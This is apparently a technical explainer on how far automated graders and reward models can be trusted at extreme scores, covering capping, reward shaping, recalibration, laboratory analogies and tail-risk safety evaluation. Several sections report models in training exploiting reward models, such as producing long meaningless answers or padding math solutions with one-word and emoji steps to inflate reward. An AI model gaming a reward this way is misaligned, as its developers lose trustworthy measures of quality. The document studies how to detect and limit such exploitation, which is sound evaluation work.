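The final test needs new data because some bands pass by chance. Suppose 20 bands all have errors slightly too large to qualify, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If the bands are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A second set of ratings would expose most such mistakes. But if the evaluator then adjusts the limits to fit the second set, the new limits need to be tested on a third set.

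### How many outputs the ends require

A random sample of 1,000 outputs has only 10 in its top 1%. Suppose all 10 are good. If the true share of good outputs in that region were p, the chance of this result would be p^10. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. So a quarter of the outputs in that region could still be bad.

| Rated outputs in the top 1% | Random outputs needed to supply them | Lower bound if all are good | Lower bound if one is bad |
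|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 74% | 61% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 90% | 85% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 97% | 95% |
| 299 | 29,900 | 99% | 98% |

A bound of 99% therefore requires about 300 rated outputs from the top 1%, all of them good. The grader must score about 30,000 outputs to find them, but raters need to see only the top 300. The calculation assumes independent outputs, so 300 answers to 30 prompts would be weaker evidence than 300 answers to 300 different prompts.

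These bounds apply to the top 1% as a whole. Only about 30 of the 300 outputs come from the top 0.1%, and even if all 30 were good, they would support a bound of just 90%. How far up the score range the ratings must reach depends on how the scores will be used. A system that keeps the best of 64 outputs picks from the top 1% nearly half the time, while one that keeps the best of 1,000 picks from the top 0.1% about 63% of the time. The trusted range has to end where the rated outputs run out, even if the curve is still rising.

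### Are the ends more reliable than the middle?

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* that their reward models were more reliable at high and low scores than at moderate ones. This seems to conflict with concerns about extreme scores.

To measure reliability, they had a language model write 10 programs for each of 164 Python problems. They grouped programs with similar scores and calculated the share of correct programs in each group, then repeated the process ten times. They considered a score reliable if its group had about the same share of correct programs each time. Scores at the ends of the range were more reliable than those in the middle, both on these problems and on two other sets of programming problems and two of school mathematics.

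Part of this pattern arises because sampling error is largest when the true percentage is near 50. The share of correct programs in a group of n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share. For a group of 100, that is 5 percentage points when p is 0.5 and 2.2 when p is 0.95. If moderate scores correspond to a success rate near one half, repeated measurements will vary most there even if the grader is equally well calibrated everywhere. A moderate score may accurately indicate that the program has an even chance of being correct.

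Zhang and colleagues also used R², the share of the variation in the groups' success rates that a straight line based on the score explains. It was 0.886 for all programs, 0.952 when they kept only the highest- and lowest-scored programs for each problem, and 0.454 when they kept only the highest. But R² depends on how widely the scores are spread as well as on the grader's accuracy. For a line with slope b and scatter of variance σ² around it,

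R² = b² Var(s) / (b² Var(s) + σ²).

If b and σ are both 1, R² is 0.5 when the scores have a variance of 1 and 0.9 when they have a variance of 9. Keeping both ends of the score range increases the variance and keeping only the top reduces it, so R² doesn't isolate the grader's accuracy at the top in either case.

Zhang and colleagues used this finding to develop policy filtration, which trains a model mainly on outputs whose scores seem reliable. On the 164 Python problems, a model trained on the best- and worst-scored answers solved 82.4%, compared with 80.2% for one trained on all the answers and 75.8% for one trained on only the best. A model trained on an even mix of the best answers and randomly chosen others solved 82.9%.

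These gains may not come from avoiding unreliable scores. On the mathematics problems, filtering also helped when a program checked the final answers against the solutions, a method with no unreliable middle range. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8% on one set and from 90.8% to 91.2% on the other. The baseline in that test was standard training, which did not sample several answers per problem, so the extra sampling may explain some of the improvement.

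The study is compatible with Gui and colleagues' finding that the top eighth of scores was usually at least as good as the rest. It provides little evidence about the extreme top, because only 16 of its 1,640 programs were in the top 1%. One of its examples, a program for converting fractions to decimals, shows the kind of error that can accumulate among the highest scores. The program received a high score even though it combined two correct methods incorrectly. It stored the decimal point in the list of digits but placed the parentheses around repeating digits as if the point were stored elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues report that even GPT-4 could hardly detect the mistake.

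Gui and colleagues' six failures were all in code generation, where Zhang and colleagues found high scores reliable. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model on programs from the same language model they later trained, while the failing reward models scored programs from four unrelated language models. Neither the ends nor the middle of a scale is reliable for every grader, so the evaluator has to check both, and the trusted range may have a gap in it.

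### A limit on N tested on held-out data

In best-of-N selection, limiting N has a similar effect to setting an upper limit on the score, because a small N makes selections from the extreme top rare. Gui and colleagues tested a way to choose this limit from reference data. Given K rated outputs for a prompt, the expected result for every N up to K is

V(N) = Σ_{j=N}^{K} [C(j−1, N−1) / C(K, N)] c_j,

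where c_j is 1 if the output with the jth lowest score is correct and 0 if it is not, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that output j has the highest score among N outputs drawn at random, which requires the other N − 1 to come from the j − 1 outputs below it. Suppose four outputs, from the lowest score to the highest, are wrong, right, right and wrong. Then V(N) is 0.5 for N = 1 and N = 2, 0.25 for N = 3, and 0 for N = 4.

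For each of 65 combinations of task and reward model, Gui and colleagues split the data in half. On one half, they measured the tail excess, which is how much more often the top four of 32 answers were correct than the average answer. If the tail excess was negative, they capped N at whichever of eight values from 1 to 32 gave the best result on that half. Otherwise they left N at 32. They then measured the effect of the cap on the other half and repeated the test with the halves swapped.

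The caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across the 65 combinations (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). The six combinations with negative tail excess gained 9.2 points on average, which accounts for nearly all of the overall gain. Four of these six gains remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many combinations. Three of those four came from the reward models whose accuracy was highest at N = 1, so their trusted range for selection was empty.

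As a check, Gui and colleagues included a deliberately crude grader that scored answers by verbosity. It had negative tail excess on all five tasks, and the caps clearly helped on three.

Rank accuracy was nearly as good as tail excess at predicting where a cap would help (AUC 0.972 against 0.983), and the interval for the difference (−0.003 to 0.042) includes zero. The AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random case in which a cap clearly helped as riskier than a random case in which it did not. A cap clearly helped in only nine of the 130 test halves, too few to distinguish the two measures well.

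A hard cap also did not clearly outperform a softer rule that sometimes picks lower-ranked answers. The softer rule, whose degree of softness was chosen on the first half of the data, gained 0.68 points on average and 9.2 on the six failing combinations.

The size of the top group had little effect on the overall prediction, but it changed individual results. Widening the group from the top four answers to the top eight moved the tail excess of one failing reward model, Eurus-7B, from −0.014 to +0.003, so an audit based on the wider group would have missed this failure.

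### Proxy points in training

Training needs a different kind of limit because the model's average score rises as it learns. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "proxy point" for the reward value beyond which further increases lower true quality.

The researchers trained GPT-2 to write the next line in conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the original reply. The other measured whether the new line had the same intent as the original, such as asking a question or giving information. In place of human ratings, they used an evaluation score that averaged several other measures of the quality and diversity of the wording. They trained the model on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and averaged the results of five runs. With each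 reward, the evaluation score rose and then fell, and its peak marked the proxy point.

To find limits for the two rewards together, they plotted the evaluation score against both, fitted a smooth surface where there was enough data, and took the surface's highest point. This point differed from those found for each reward separately, and they attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards.

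When rewards interact, the limit for one can depend on how far the other has risen. In an invented example, true quality is x + y − x²/2 − y²/2 − xy/2, where x and y are the increases in the two rewards. If only one reward rises, quality peaks at 0.5 when that reward's increase reaches 1. If both rise, quality peaks at 0.67 when x and y are both 2/3. Raising both to their separate limits of 1 lowers quality to 0.5, the same as raising one alone to 1.

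Moskovitz and colleagues predicted their joint point from the fitted surface, and none of the individual runs had reached it. Finding it also took many training runs. They therefore proposed a second method that adjusts the limits during a single run, using periodic measurements of true quality.

A proxy point limits a model's average score, so a model can stay below the limit and still produce some outputs with extreme scores. Models with the same average score can also differ in true quality.

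Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, encountered this problem when they located proxy points with learned reward models. They trained reward models of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters on labels from a gold reward model with 8 billion. They then trained a language model against the smaller reward models, without a KL penalty, and noted the score the smaller models gave when the gold score began to fall. They repeated this several times and chose the most cautious limit.

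In new runs they held the reward score near that limit, but the gold score kept changing. They conclude that the reward score alone may not be enough to show when overoptimization begins. They were testing a rival to their own method, and their technique for holding the score was unstable, so their implementation may have contributed to the failure.

Their own method defines the trusted region by the text of the output instead of its score. They train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in the reward model's training data. A response is "supported" if it contains no token to which this model assigns a near-zero probability, in practice below about 1 in 10,000. They compared responses with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. In three training runs, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons involving supported responses and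 58% to 62% of those involving unsupported ones. Unsupported responses also became more common as training continued.

These results suggest that a high score is less trustworthy on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. But the reward model still got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong on supported responses, so familiarity can supplement quality ratings but not replace them.

### Correcting scores instead of narrowing the range

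If a grader's errors follow a stable pattern, an evaluator can correct the scores, which is called recalibration. Sunkavalli tested three corrections on the Portuguese essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. Each correction used a small set of human-scored essays, called anchors, and Sunkavalli measured the remaining error on 400 other essays. The table gives the root-mean-square error, averaged over 12 judges and 200 random splits of the data.

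| Correction | Anchor essays | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Constant offset | 10 | 167 |
| Constant offset | 30 | 162 |
| Constant offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear map | 100 | 154 |
| Percentile map | 100 | 178 |

Ten anchors were enough to get most of the benefit of an offset. The linear map, which can stretch or shrink the scale as well as shift it, had the lowest error, but its advantage over the offset was too small to distinguish from chance.

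An offset cannot repair scale compression, or any other error that varies along the scale, because it changes only one of the two parts of the mean squared error:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors.

Adding a constant can reduce the average error to zero but leaves the variance unchanged. A linear map can also correct compression by spreading the scores out. Neither can remove a judge's irregular errors on individual essays. Part of the remaining 154 points comes from errors in the human scores.

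The percentile map gives each essay the human score at the same percentile, so the essays in the judge's top tenth receive the top tenth of human scores. Sunkavalli attributes the map's larger error to overfitting, but even a perfectly estimated map would do little better. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with correlation r, and the human scores have standard deviation σ, the error is σ√(2(1 − r)) after a percentile map and σ√(1 − r²) after the best linear map. The judges' average correlation was about 0.515 and σ was about 180, which gives errors of 177 and 154 points, almost exactly the measured values.

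The best linear map has a lower error because it pulls uncertain scores towards the average. The corrected scores have a standard deviation of rσ, or about 93 points instead of 180. Few essays therefore receive a very high or very low score, which makes the map unsuitable for counting exceptional essays.

Recalibrated scores can still be too inaccurate for individual decisions. Before recalibration, with a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from the judge Nova Lite, and 1% did the reverse. An offset based on 100 anchors changed these figures to 10% and 16%, so about a quarter of all essays still got the wrong result.

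Recalibration cannot restore a ranking that the grader has lost. If average quality is the same at every score above 70, an accurate correction gives all those outputs the same value. The corrected scores are right on average, so they can extend the trusted range for measurement, but they don't help find the best output.

### When the grader changes

A change to the grader can make its old range invalid. Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions of several judges on the same essays, and average scores shifted in all five comparisons. The largest shift was from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, which scored the essays 133 points lower on average. If a school had made that switch between two equally good groups of students, the second group would have appeared 0.74 standard deviations worse. An upper limit of 800 set for Sonnet 4.5 would correspond to about 667 for Sonnet 4.6, if the shift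 is the same along the whole scale.

Recalibrating each version on 100 anchors removed the false decline on average, and 95% of individual recalibrations came within 13 points of removing it. To detect a shift, an evaluator can have both versions score the same anchors and test whether the average difference is zero. With 20 anchors, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four shifts, which ranged from 45 to 133 points. The fifth shift, 19 points, required about 100 anchors.

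The number of anchors needed depends on how much the change varies from essay to essay. For an 80% chance of detection, a shift has to be at least about 2.8 × d/√m, where d is the standard deviation of the changes and m is the number of anchors. In Sunkavalli's data d was between 47 and 104 points, so the smallest detectable shift would be about 29 to 65 points with 20 anchors and about 13 to 29 points with 100.

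A test of the average score can miss an update that raises scores at one end of the scale and lowers them at the other. The anchors should therefore include enough outputs from both ends to compare each end separately.

A change in the instructions can matter as much as a new model version. When Sunkavalli asked judges for one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity on the same essays shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. A new rubric or answer format therefore needs new reference ratings, even if the model is the same.

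## Should a score outside the range be capped, discarded or checked?

Suppose the hypothetical essay grader, which is reliable up to a score of 70, gives ten new essays the scores 20, 31, 38, 44, 50, 55, 61, 66, 82 and 97. Teachers would give the first eight essays the same marks, but they would give the ninth 88 and the tenth only 47. The true average is therefore 50.0, and the best essay is the one that scored 82. Someone who sees only the grader's scores knows that the last two are above the reliable limit, but not what marks teachers would give those essays.

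There are at least six ways to treat these two scores. Capping replaces both with 70. Gradual saturation passes all ten scores through a curve that flattens towards the top, such as 1/(1 + e^(−(s − 50)/10)). Aiming for a reference score gives each essay a reward of minus the squared distance between its score and that of a model essay, here 66. Discarding removes both essays from the data. Censoring keeps them but records each score only as "above 70". Checking sends them to a second automated grader or a person, and in this example the check gives the correct marks.

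| Option | 82 becomes | 97 becomes | Average of all ten | True mark of the essay chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 82 | 97 | 54.4 | 47 |
| Capping at 70 | 70 | 70 | 50.5 | 88 or 47, at random |
| Gradual saturation | 0.96 | 0.99 | on a new scale | 47 |
| Reference score of 66 | −256 | −961 | on a new scale | 66 |
| Discarding | removed | removed | 45.6 (eight essays) | 66 |
| Censoring | above 70 | above 70 | 36.5 to 56.5 | undecided |
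| Checking | 88 | 47 | 50.0 | 88 |

Capping keeps the number of high-scoring essays but loses their order. Unless someone stores the original scores, nobody can later tell a 97 capped to 70 from a genuine 70. The capped average is nearly right here only because the two essays deserve an average of 67.5, close to the limit.

Gradual saturation keeps the scores in order, so best-of-N selection would still choose the essay that scored 97. But it changes the size of the gaps between scores. The reward rises by 0.27 between scores of 44 and 55, but by only 0.03 between 82 and 97. This matters in training, which uses the size of the scores.

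A reference score records how far an essay is from the example, but not whether it is above or below it. The essay that scored 82 gets the same reward as the one that scored 50, although it deserves 38 points more. Discarding out-of-range scores loses the most information, because the remaining data don't show how many essays were above the limit.

Censoring keeps that number and marks the exact values as unknown. Standard statistical methods for censored data assume that each censored value is above the limit. When a model is fitted, an ordinary essay contributes the probability density at its mark to the likelihood, while a censored essay contributes the probability of exceeding 70. On that assumption, the average of the ten essays is between 50.5 and 56.5, which excludes the true value of 50.0. A grader can give a score above the limit to an essay whose quality isn't above it, so it is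 safer to record the quality as unknown, which widens the range to 36.5 to 56.5.

### Limiting rewards in training

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of limiting a reward model's scores. They first trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, to imitate the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI answers with preference labels. They then trained it on a reward model's scores using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly.

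A separate judge, DeepSeek-V3, compared the final answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length. In the formulas, r is the original score, and the mean μ, standard deviation s, minimum and maximum are running values updated during training.

| Treatment of the score | Reward used in training | Final win rate |
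|---|---|---|
| None | r | 0.1% |
| Standardizing | (r − μ)/s | 0.0% |
| Capping at one standard deviation from the mean | r, kept between μ − s and μ + s | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − high reference score) | 47.6% |
| Min-max scaling | (r − minimum)/(maximum − minimum) | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid centered on reference answers | σ(r − reference score) | 70.8% |

The model trained on unshaped scores lost almost every comparison, although its reward kept rising. Its answers had become long and often meaningless. For example, when a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it strung together technical and decorative words.

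These win rates are for the models after one full pass through the training data. Limiting the reward did much less to improve the best version from any point in each run, so a developer could have avoided much of the damage by stopping the unshaped run before it declined. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the main benefit of the sigmoid is that the choice of stopping point matters less.

### Moving limits and fixed limits

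Capping rewards at one standard deviation from the mean failed completely. In a separate test, capping them at a constant such as 5 substantially reduced the decline. A stronger KL penalty had a similar effect.

The difference may be due to where the limits come from, though the study did not test this directly. A limit of μ + s depends on the scores of the model in training. Suppose the scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the cap at 3. If the model learns to exploit the grader and its average rises to 8, the cap rises to 9, and an answer that scores 9 still gets a higher reward than one that scores 7. A limit based on reference data would not move. The centered sigmoid also has a fixed reference, because it compares each answer with answers from the model before reinforcement learning.

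Min-max scaling doesn't fit this explanation as well, since it also uses running limits and still reached 67%. It may have worked because it shrinks the rewards. If the lowest and highest scores so far are −10 and 10, it divides every difference between scores by 20. With a KL penalty, this has the same effect as making the penalty 20 times as strong. But when Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass through the data, the win rate with min-max scaling declined, while the sigmoid's stayed comparatively high.

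The log-sigmoid result suggests that flattening the reward at the top is not enough. Far above their centers, the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid have nearly the same slope, about e^(−x) at a distance x above the center. But the log-sigmoid is centered higher, at the estimated 85th percentile of the reference answers' scores, so it starts to flatten at a higher score. It also has no lower limit.

The sigmoid reward is the estimated probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference answer, according to the preference formula that reward models use. An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.50, and one that scores 3 points more earns 0.95. Another 3 points add less than 0.05. Centering scores on the reference answer's score also avoids the problem that a fixed ceiling, such as 5, may be strict on one prompt and lax on another. Fu and colleagues found that one reference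 answer per prompt was enough.

The estimated probabilities matched the win rates measured by DeepSeek-V3 fairly well up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference, and less well beyond that. The sigmoid therefore still gives some reward for gains where the scores are unreliable. A hard cap at 0.8 would follow the evidence more closely, but the comparison did not include one.

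### Why the benefit depends on the algorithm

PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to predict future rewards. Fu and colleagues think very large rewards disrupt the critic and, through it, the language model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic and instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards.

The sigmoid made less difference under GRPO. On a set of dialogue prompts, the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 68% to 52% with unshaped scores and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B did slightly better without the sigmoid (84%) than with it (81%).

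GRPO may also undo part of the shaping. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three answers score 3, 4 and 5 points above the reference. Without shaping, GRPO turns these scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With shaping, the sigmoid first compresses them to 0.953, 0.982 and 0.993, and GRPO then stretches these to −1.36, 0.35 and 1.01, so the answer with the most extreme score still gets a strong push. A hard cap at 3 would give all three answers the same reward, and GRPO would not favor any of them. A developer who uses GRPO should therefore check how much of a limit's effect remains after this step.

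### Matching the score of a human example

An earlier method makes the best possible reward depend on a human example. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model for matching the score of a human-written answer to the same prompt. Their reward was

−(R(model's answer) − R(human answer))²,

where R is the reward model's score. The model doesn't have to copy the human text. It only has to write something that the reward model scores about as highly, so it gains nothing by pushing the score to an extreme. Unlike a proxy point, which a developer has to find by measuring true quality during training, this target comes directly from the examples.

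The method worked well where the ordinary reward was easy to exploit. Rita and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Maximizing the classifier's score produced nearly perfect scores but very unnatural text. Matching the scores of human reviews kept the text as natural as direct imitation did, and more of the reviews were positive than with imitation.

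On a second task, summarizing Reddit posts, the ordinary reward did no visible harm. The human summaries scored 4.14 on average, those from the model trained to maximize the reward 5.64, and those from the model trained to match the human scores 4.17. An LLM judge rated both models' summaries above the human ones for success, factual accuracy and naturalness. Its ratings for both models were between 0.97 and 1, too close to the maximum to show whether holding the score down had reduced quality.

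The formula has a drawback when a model could surpass its examples. If a human answer scores 4, an answer that scores 6 gets the same reward as one that scores 2. The formula also penalizes variation, because the average squared difference equals the square of the average difference plus the variance of the differences. A model whose answers are as good as the examples on average still loses reward if some are better and others worse. Capping the reward at the example's score would avoid penalizing better answers, but it wouldn't give them any extra reward.

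Matching one score also leaves qualities it doesn't measure, such as length, uncontrolled. The model's summaries averaged 138 tokens, while the human ones averaged 40. Rita and colleagues added length as a second target, which brought the model's average down to 39. The method needs a human example for every training prompt, which limits where developers can use it.

### A cap on rewards for reasoning steps

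When a reward is a sum of many scores, the cap has to limit the sum. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used reward models to score each step of a mathematical solution, and added these scores to a reward for a correct final answer. Since nearly every step had a positive score, the language model learned to write more steps. In one solution it kept adding pointless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, and received a total reward of 146.

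Capping each score at, say, 0.9 would not have prevented this, because 100 steps could still earn 90 points. The researchers therefore subtracted a threshold η and capped the result at zero:

step reward = min(score − η, 0).

In that solution, the first five steps scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, and three of the useless later steps scored 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. Without the cap, those three steps raise the total by 0.45. With the cap and η = 0.9, they lower it by 2.25, and the five good steps add nothing. The step scores can then total at most zero, however long the solution is.

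They also tried subtracting the next step's score from each step's score. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total depends only on the first step's score. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on the MATH competition problems when the model always chose the most likely token.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.6% |
| Plus step scores, uncapped | 11.2% |
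| Plus step scores, capped | 30.3% |
| Plus differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Plus step scores with both changes | 31.4% |

The uncapped figure comes from the first of five passes through the training data because accuracy fell further afterwards. The cap prevented nearly all of this harm, but the step scores then added little to the reward for correct answers, which shows that a limit can stop a model from exploiting a score without making the score informative.

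Scores in the middle of a scale can also be unreliable. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) states that a rubric judge's intermediate grade could make the reward unstable. The developers removed that grade from the reward and gave credit for a criterion only when an answer fully satisfied it. As a result, a nearly complete answer receives no more credit than one that fails entirely.

### Sending doubtful cases to a second grader

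Checking every output with a strong judge is often too slow for training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, reserved the strong judge for doubtful cases. Their reward model compared two answers at a time and estimated how much the pair differed from its training data. If this estimate exceeded a threshold, a slower LLM judge, which reasons before giving a verdict, made the comparison instead. With the same number of calls to the strong judge, this rule gave better results than sending it randomly chosen pairs, both on accuracy tests and in training.

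Xu and colleagues didn't use the closeness of a comparison to decide when to consult a stronger judge. People may disagree about two nearly equal answers, and a stronger judge then adds little. It is more likely to help when the reward model scores text unlike anything it was trained on.

This test would miss some of the errors that a score limit would catch, because an answer may receive an extreme score even though its text looks familiar. A score limit would miss unusual answers that receive ordinary scores. A developer who has the resources could send both kinds of answer to the second grader.

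Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, found that calling a stronger judge in uncertain cases improved accuracy on a benchmark of answer choices. But giving the first judge specific criteria for the task and averaging several of its scores improved accuracy more for the same cost. Averaging can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time, so a second judge is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first judge's.

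### How clinical laboratories handle results outside the range

A medical laboratory has a similar problem when a sample contains more of a substance than its equipment can measure accurately. CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), the US government's guidance for laboratory inspectors, requires the laboratory to report the result as greater than its highest limit, dilute the sample and measure it again, or send it to a reference laboratory. These options correspond to censoring the result, bringing the sample back into the trusted range, and asking a second grader. The guidance doesn't list dropping the result as an option.

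Laboratories also have to keep testing the limits of the range they can report. US regulations (eCFR) list this range among the contents of a laboratory's written procedures. For many tests, CMS requires a check with at least a very low, a middle and a very high value every six months, and again when the laboratory changes all the reagents for a procedure. Replacing the model behind an automated grader is comparable to changing all the reagents.

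Dilution needs its own limit. In *Assay performance verification and reference interval establishment for PIVKA-II*, a study of a blood test, researchers diluted three highly concentrated samples tenfold. They accepted the method if the new measurements were between 80% and 120% of the expected values. They could then report results up to ten times the normal upper limit.

*Post-analytical laboratory work* (Lenicek Krleza, Honovic and colleagues, 2019), a set of national recommendations for Croatian laboratories, calls for a maximum dilution for each test. It advises laboratories to repeat only measurements that the equipment flags, because retesting takes time and money. If a result remains unacceptable after further checks, the laboratory leaves the number out of the report but explains why it is invalid and what to do next, so the physician knows that a result is missing.

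A case from a Chinese hospital shows the danger of ignoring these rules. *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a woman with high blood pressure late in pregnancy. The equipment could measure protein concentrations up to 200 mg/dL directly. It read 376 for her sample and 457 after a twofold dilution, and flagged both as out of range. The flag prevented the laboratory's software from converting the units. A staff member deleted the flag, and the laboratory reported 457 grams per litre instead of the correct 5.3.

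After the patient's physician questioned the result, the laboratory repeated the test with the same dilution. The new reading was within 1% of the first, so the staff accepted it, although both readings contained the same error.

Xiao and colleagues later measured samples with known concentrations. Three samples with 741, 823 and 926 mg/dL gave direct readings of 372, 380 and 390, so a true difference of 185 between the lowest and highest appeared as 18. A tenfold dilution gave 691, 717 and 807, close enough to the known values to meet the laboratory's standards.

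The comparison with automated graders has limits. Diluting a sample tenfold divides its concentration by ten, but there is no similar way to adjust an essay. The closest equivalent is a test with a higher range, such as a direct comparison with excellent essays or a rubric that distinguishes between strong answers. The flagged laboratory readings also came from samples with a lot of protein, whereas a grader may give an extreme score to a poor output.

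### Which option suits which use

In selection, discarding can work well because other candidates are available. The earlier grader, for example, ranks every output correctly except the 1% it scores highest, which are worthless. The table shows the average quality of the output chosen from 256 candidates, with a limit at the 98th percentile of scores. The last column is for a grader that makes no mistakes.

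| Rule | Top 1% worthless | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every score | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Cap, then choose among ties at random | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Discard outputs above the limit | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Discarding prevents a very bad result when the grader is wrong and loses almost nothing when it is right. Capping does worse because it chooses at random among all the outputs above the limit, half of which are worthless. A lower cap, at the 86th percentile, would raise the result to 0.86. Discarding depends on having the right limit, though. With a limit at the 99.5th percentile, half of the worthless outputs would remain, and the result would drop to 0.27. Someone looking for a single exceptional output should check the highest-scored candidates instead, since discarding could remove the output they want.

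For training, the evidence favors capping the reward at a fixed limit derived from reference data. The cap removes the incentive to push scores any higher. With a weak KL penalty, training then moves the model towards all the outputs that score above the cap, in the same proportions as the starting model produced them. The cap should therefore be low enough that these outputs are good on average.

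Capping still gives the highest reward to an output that exploits the grader. Discarding that output, as policy filtration does when a score is judged unreliable, withholds the reward but doesn't directly penalize the exploit. Only a check can replace a false high score with a low one, so developers should check some of the highest-scored outputs throughout training. Public reports rarely give outsiders enough information to judge a developer's limits on scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that the reports on three recent Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, don't state whether the scores used as rewards were calibrated.

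For measurement, it is usually best to record the score as out of range and check either all such outputs or a random sample of them. An average needs more checking when more outputs are out of range. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are out of range on a scale from 0 to 100, their unknown quality can change the overall average by at most 2 points, which may not matter. If 200 are out of range, the possible change is 20 points, and the evaluator needs to check a sample and weight its results by the share of all outputs that are out of range. This reasoning applies only to averages, because in a safety evaluation even 20 out-of-range outputs may include the only dangerous ones.

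## What is lost when extreme scores are discarded from a safety evaluation?

Safety evaluations are often meant to measure how bad a system's rarest outputs are, and only a handful of outputs provide evidence of that, so discarding extreme scores can discard the evidence. Statisticians usually remove outliers for a different purpose, which is to keep them from distorting an average. Suppose 1,000 harm scores average 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a software fault turns one score of 20 into 10,000. The average rises to about 30, and removing the faulty score restores it. Removing a genuine score by mistake would have little effect on the average, because the other 999 contain almost all the information about it.

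Rare outputs matter because popular systems answer so many queries. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, a model that handles a million queries a day gives one harmful answer a day on average, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests to several models and had an automated judge rate the answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

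### Ten dangerous outputs in a million

Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000,000 outputs are dangerous. A grader gives the top harm score of 100 to 95% of the dangerous outputs and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The table shows the expected numbers.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 9.5 | 1,000 | about 1,010 |
| Lower score | 0.5 | 998,990 | about 998,990 |

Under 1% of the top-scored outputs are dangerous, so someone who dismisses each of them as a grader error is correct about 99% of the time. Discarding all the top-scored outputs also barely changes the average, which falls from 20.08 to 20.00 if the other outputs average 20. But it removes 95% of the dangerous outputs. Any that remain have lower scores, so nobody has a particular reason to look at them.

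Discarding top-scored outputs is hard to justify even though about 99% of them are harmless, because discarding a dangerous one can hide a serious failure, while reading a harmless one wastes only a few minutes. The top scores also make dangerous outputs much easier to find. A reviewer has to read about 106 top-scored outputs to find a dangerous one, compared with about 100,000 outputs picked at random.

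### Trimmed averages

A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores before averaging. Trimming 1% from each end removes the 10,000 highest scores in the example, including all 1,010 top scores. Trimming 0.1% still removes 1,000 of the 1,010, including nearly all of the detected dangerous outputs.

Trimming can also hide a large change for the worse. Suppose the next version of the model produces 9,000 dangerous outputs instead of 10. The number of top scores shows the change clearly, rising from about 1,010 to about 9,500, but 1% trimming still removes all of them. The ordinary average barely shows the change either, because it rises by only 0.7 points.

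### Medians and majority votes

Taking the median of several judges' scores can remove a warning without anyone deciding to discard it. With five judges, the median reaches the top score only if at least three of them give it.

Taking the median works very well if all the judges are good and make their mistakes independently. With the error rates in the example, the median of five judges would be the top score for 99.9% of the dangerous outputs and almost none of the harmless ones. But suppose only one judge is good at recognizing this kind of danger. It gives the top score to 95% of the dangerous outputs, and each of the others does so for 20%. The median is then the top score for only 17%, so the jury misses about eight of the ten dangerous outputs, while the good judge alone would have caught nine or ten.

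Judges also share errors, and a median cannot correct an error that most of them make. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them worth only about 3.5 independent judges. The errors of the most accurate judges were more correlated, at 0.56, and these judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

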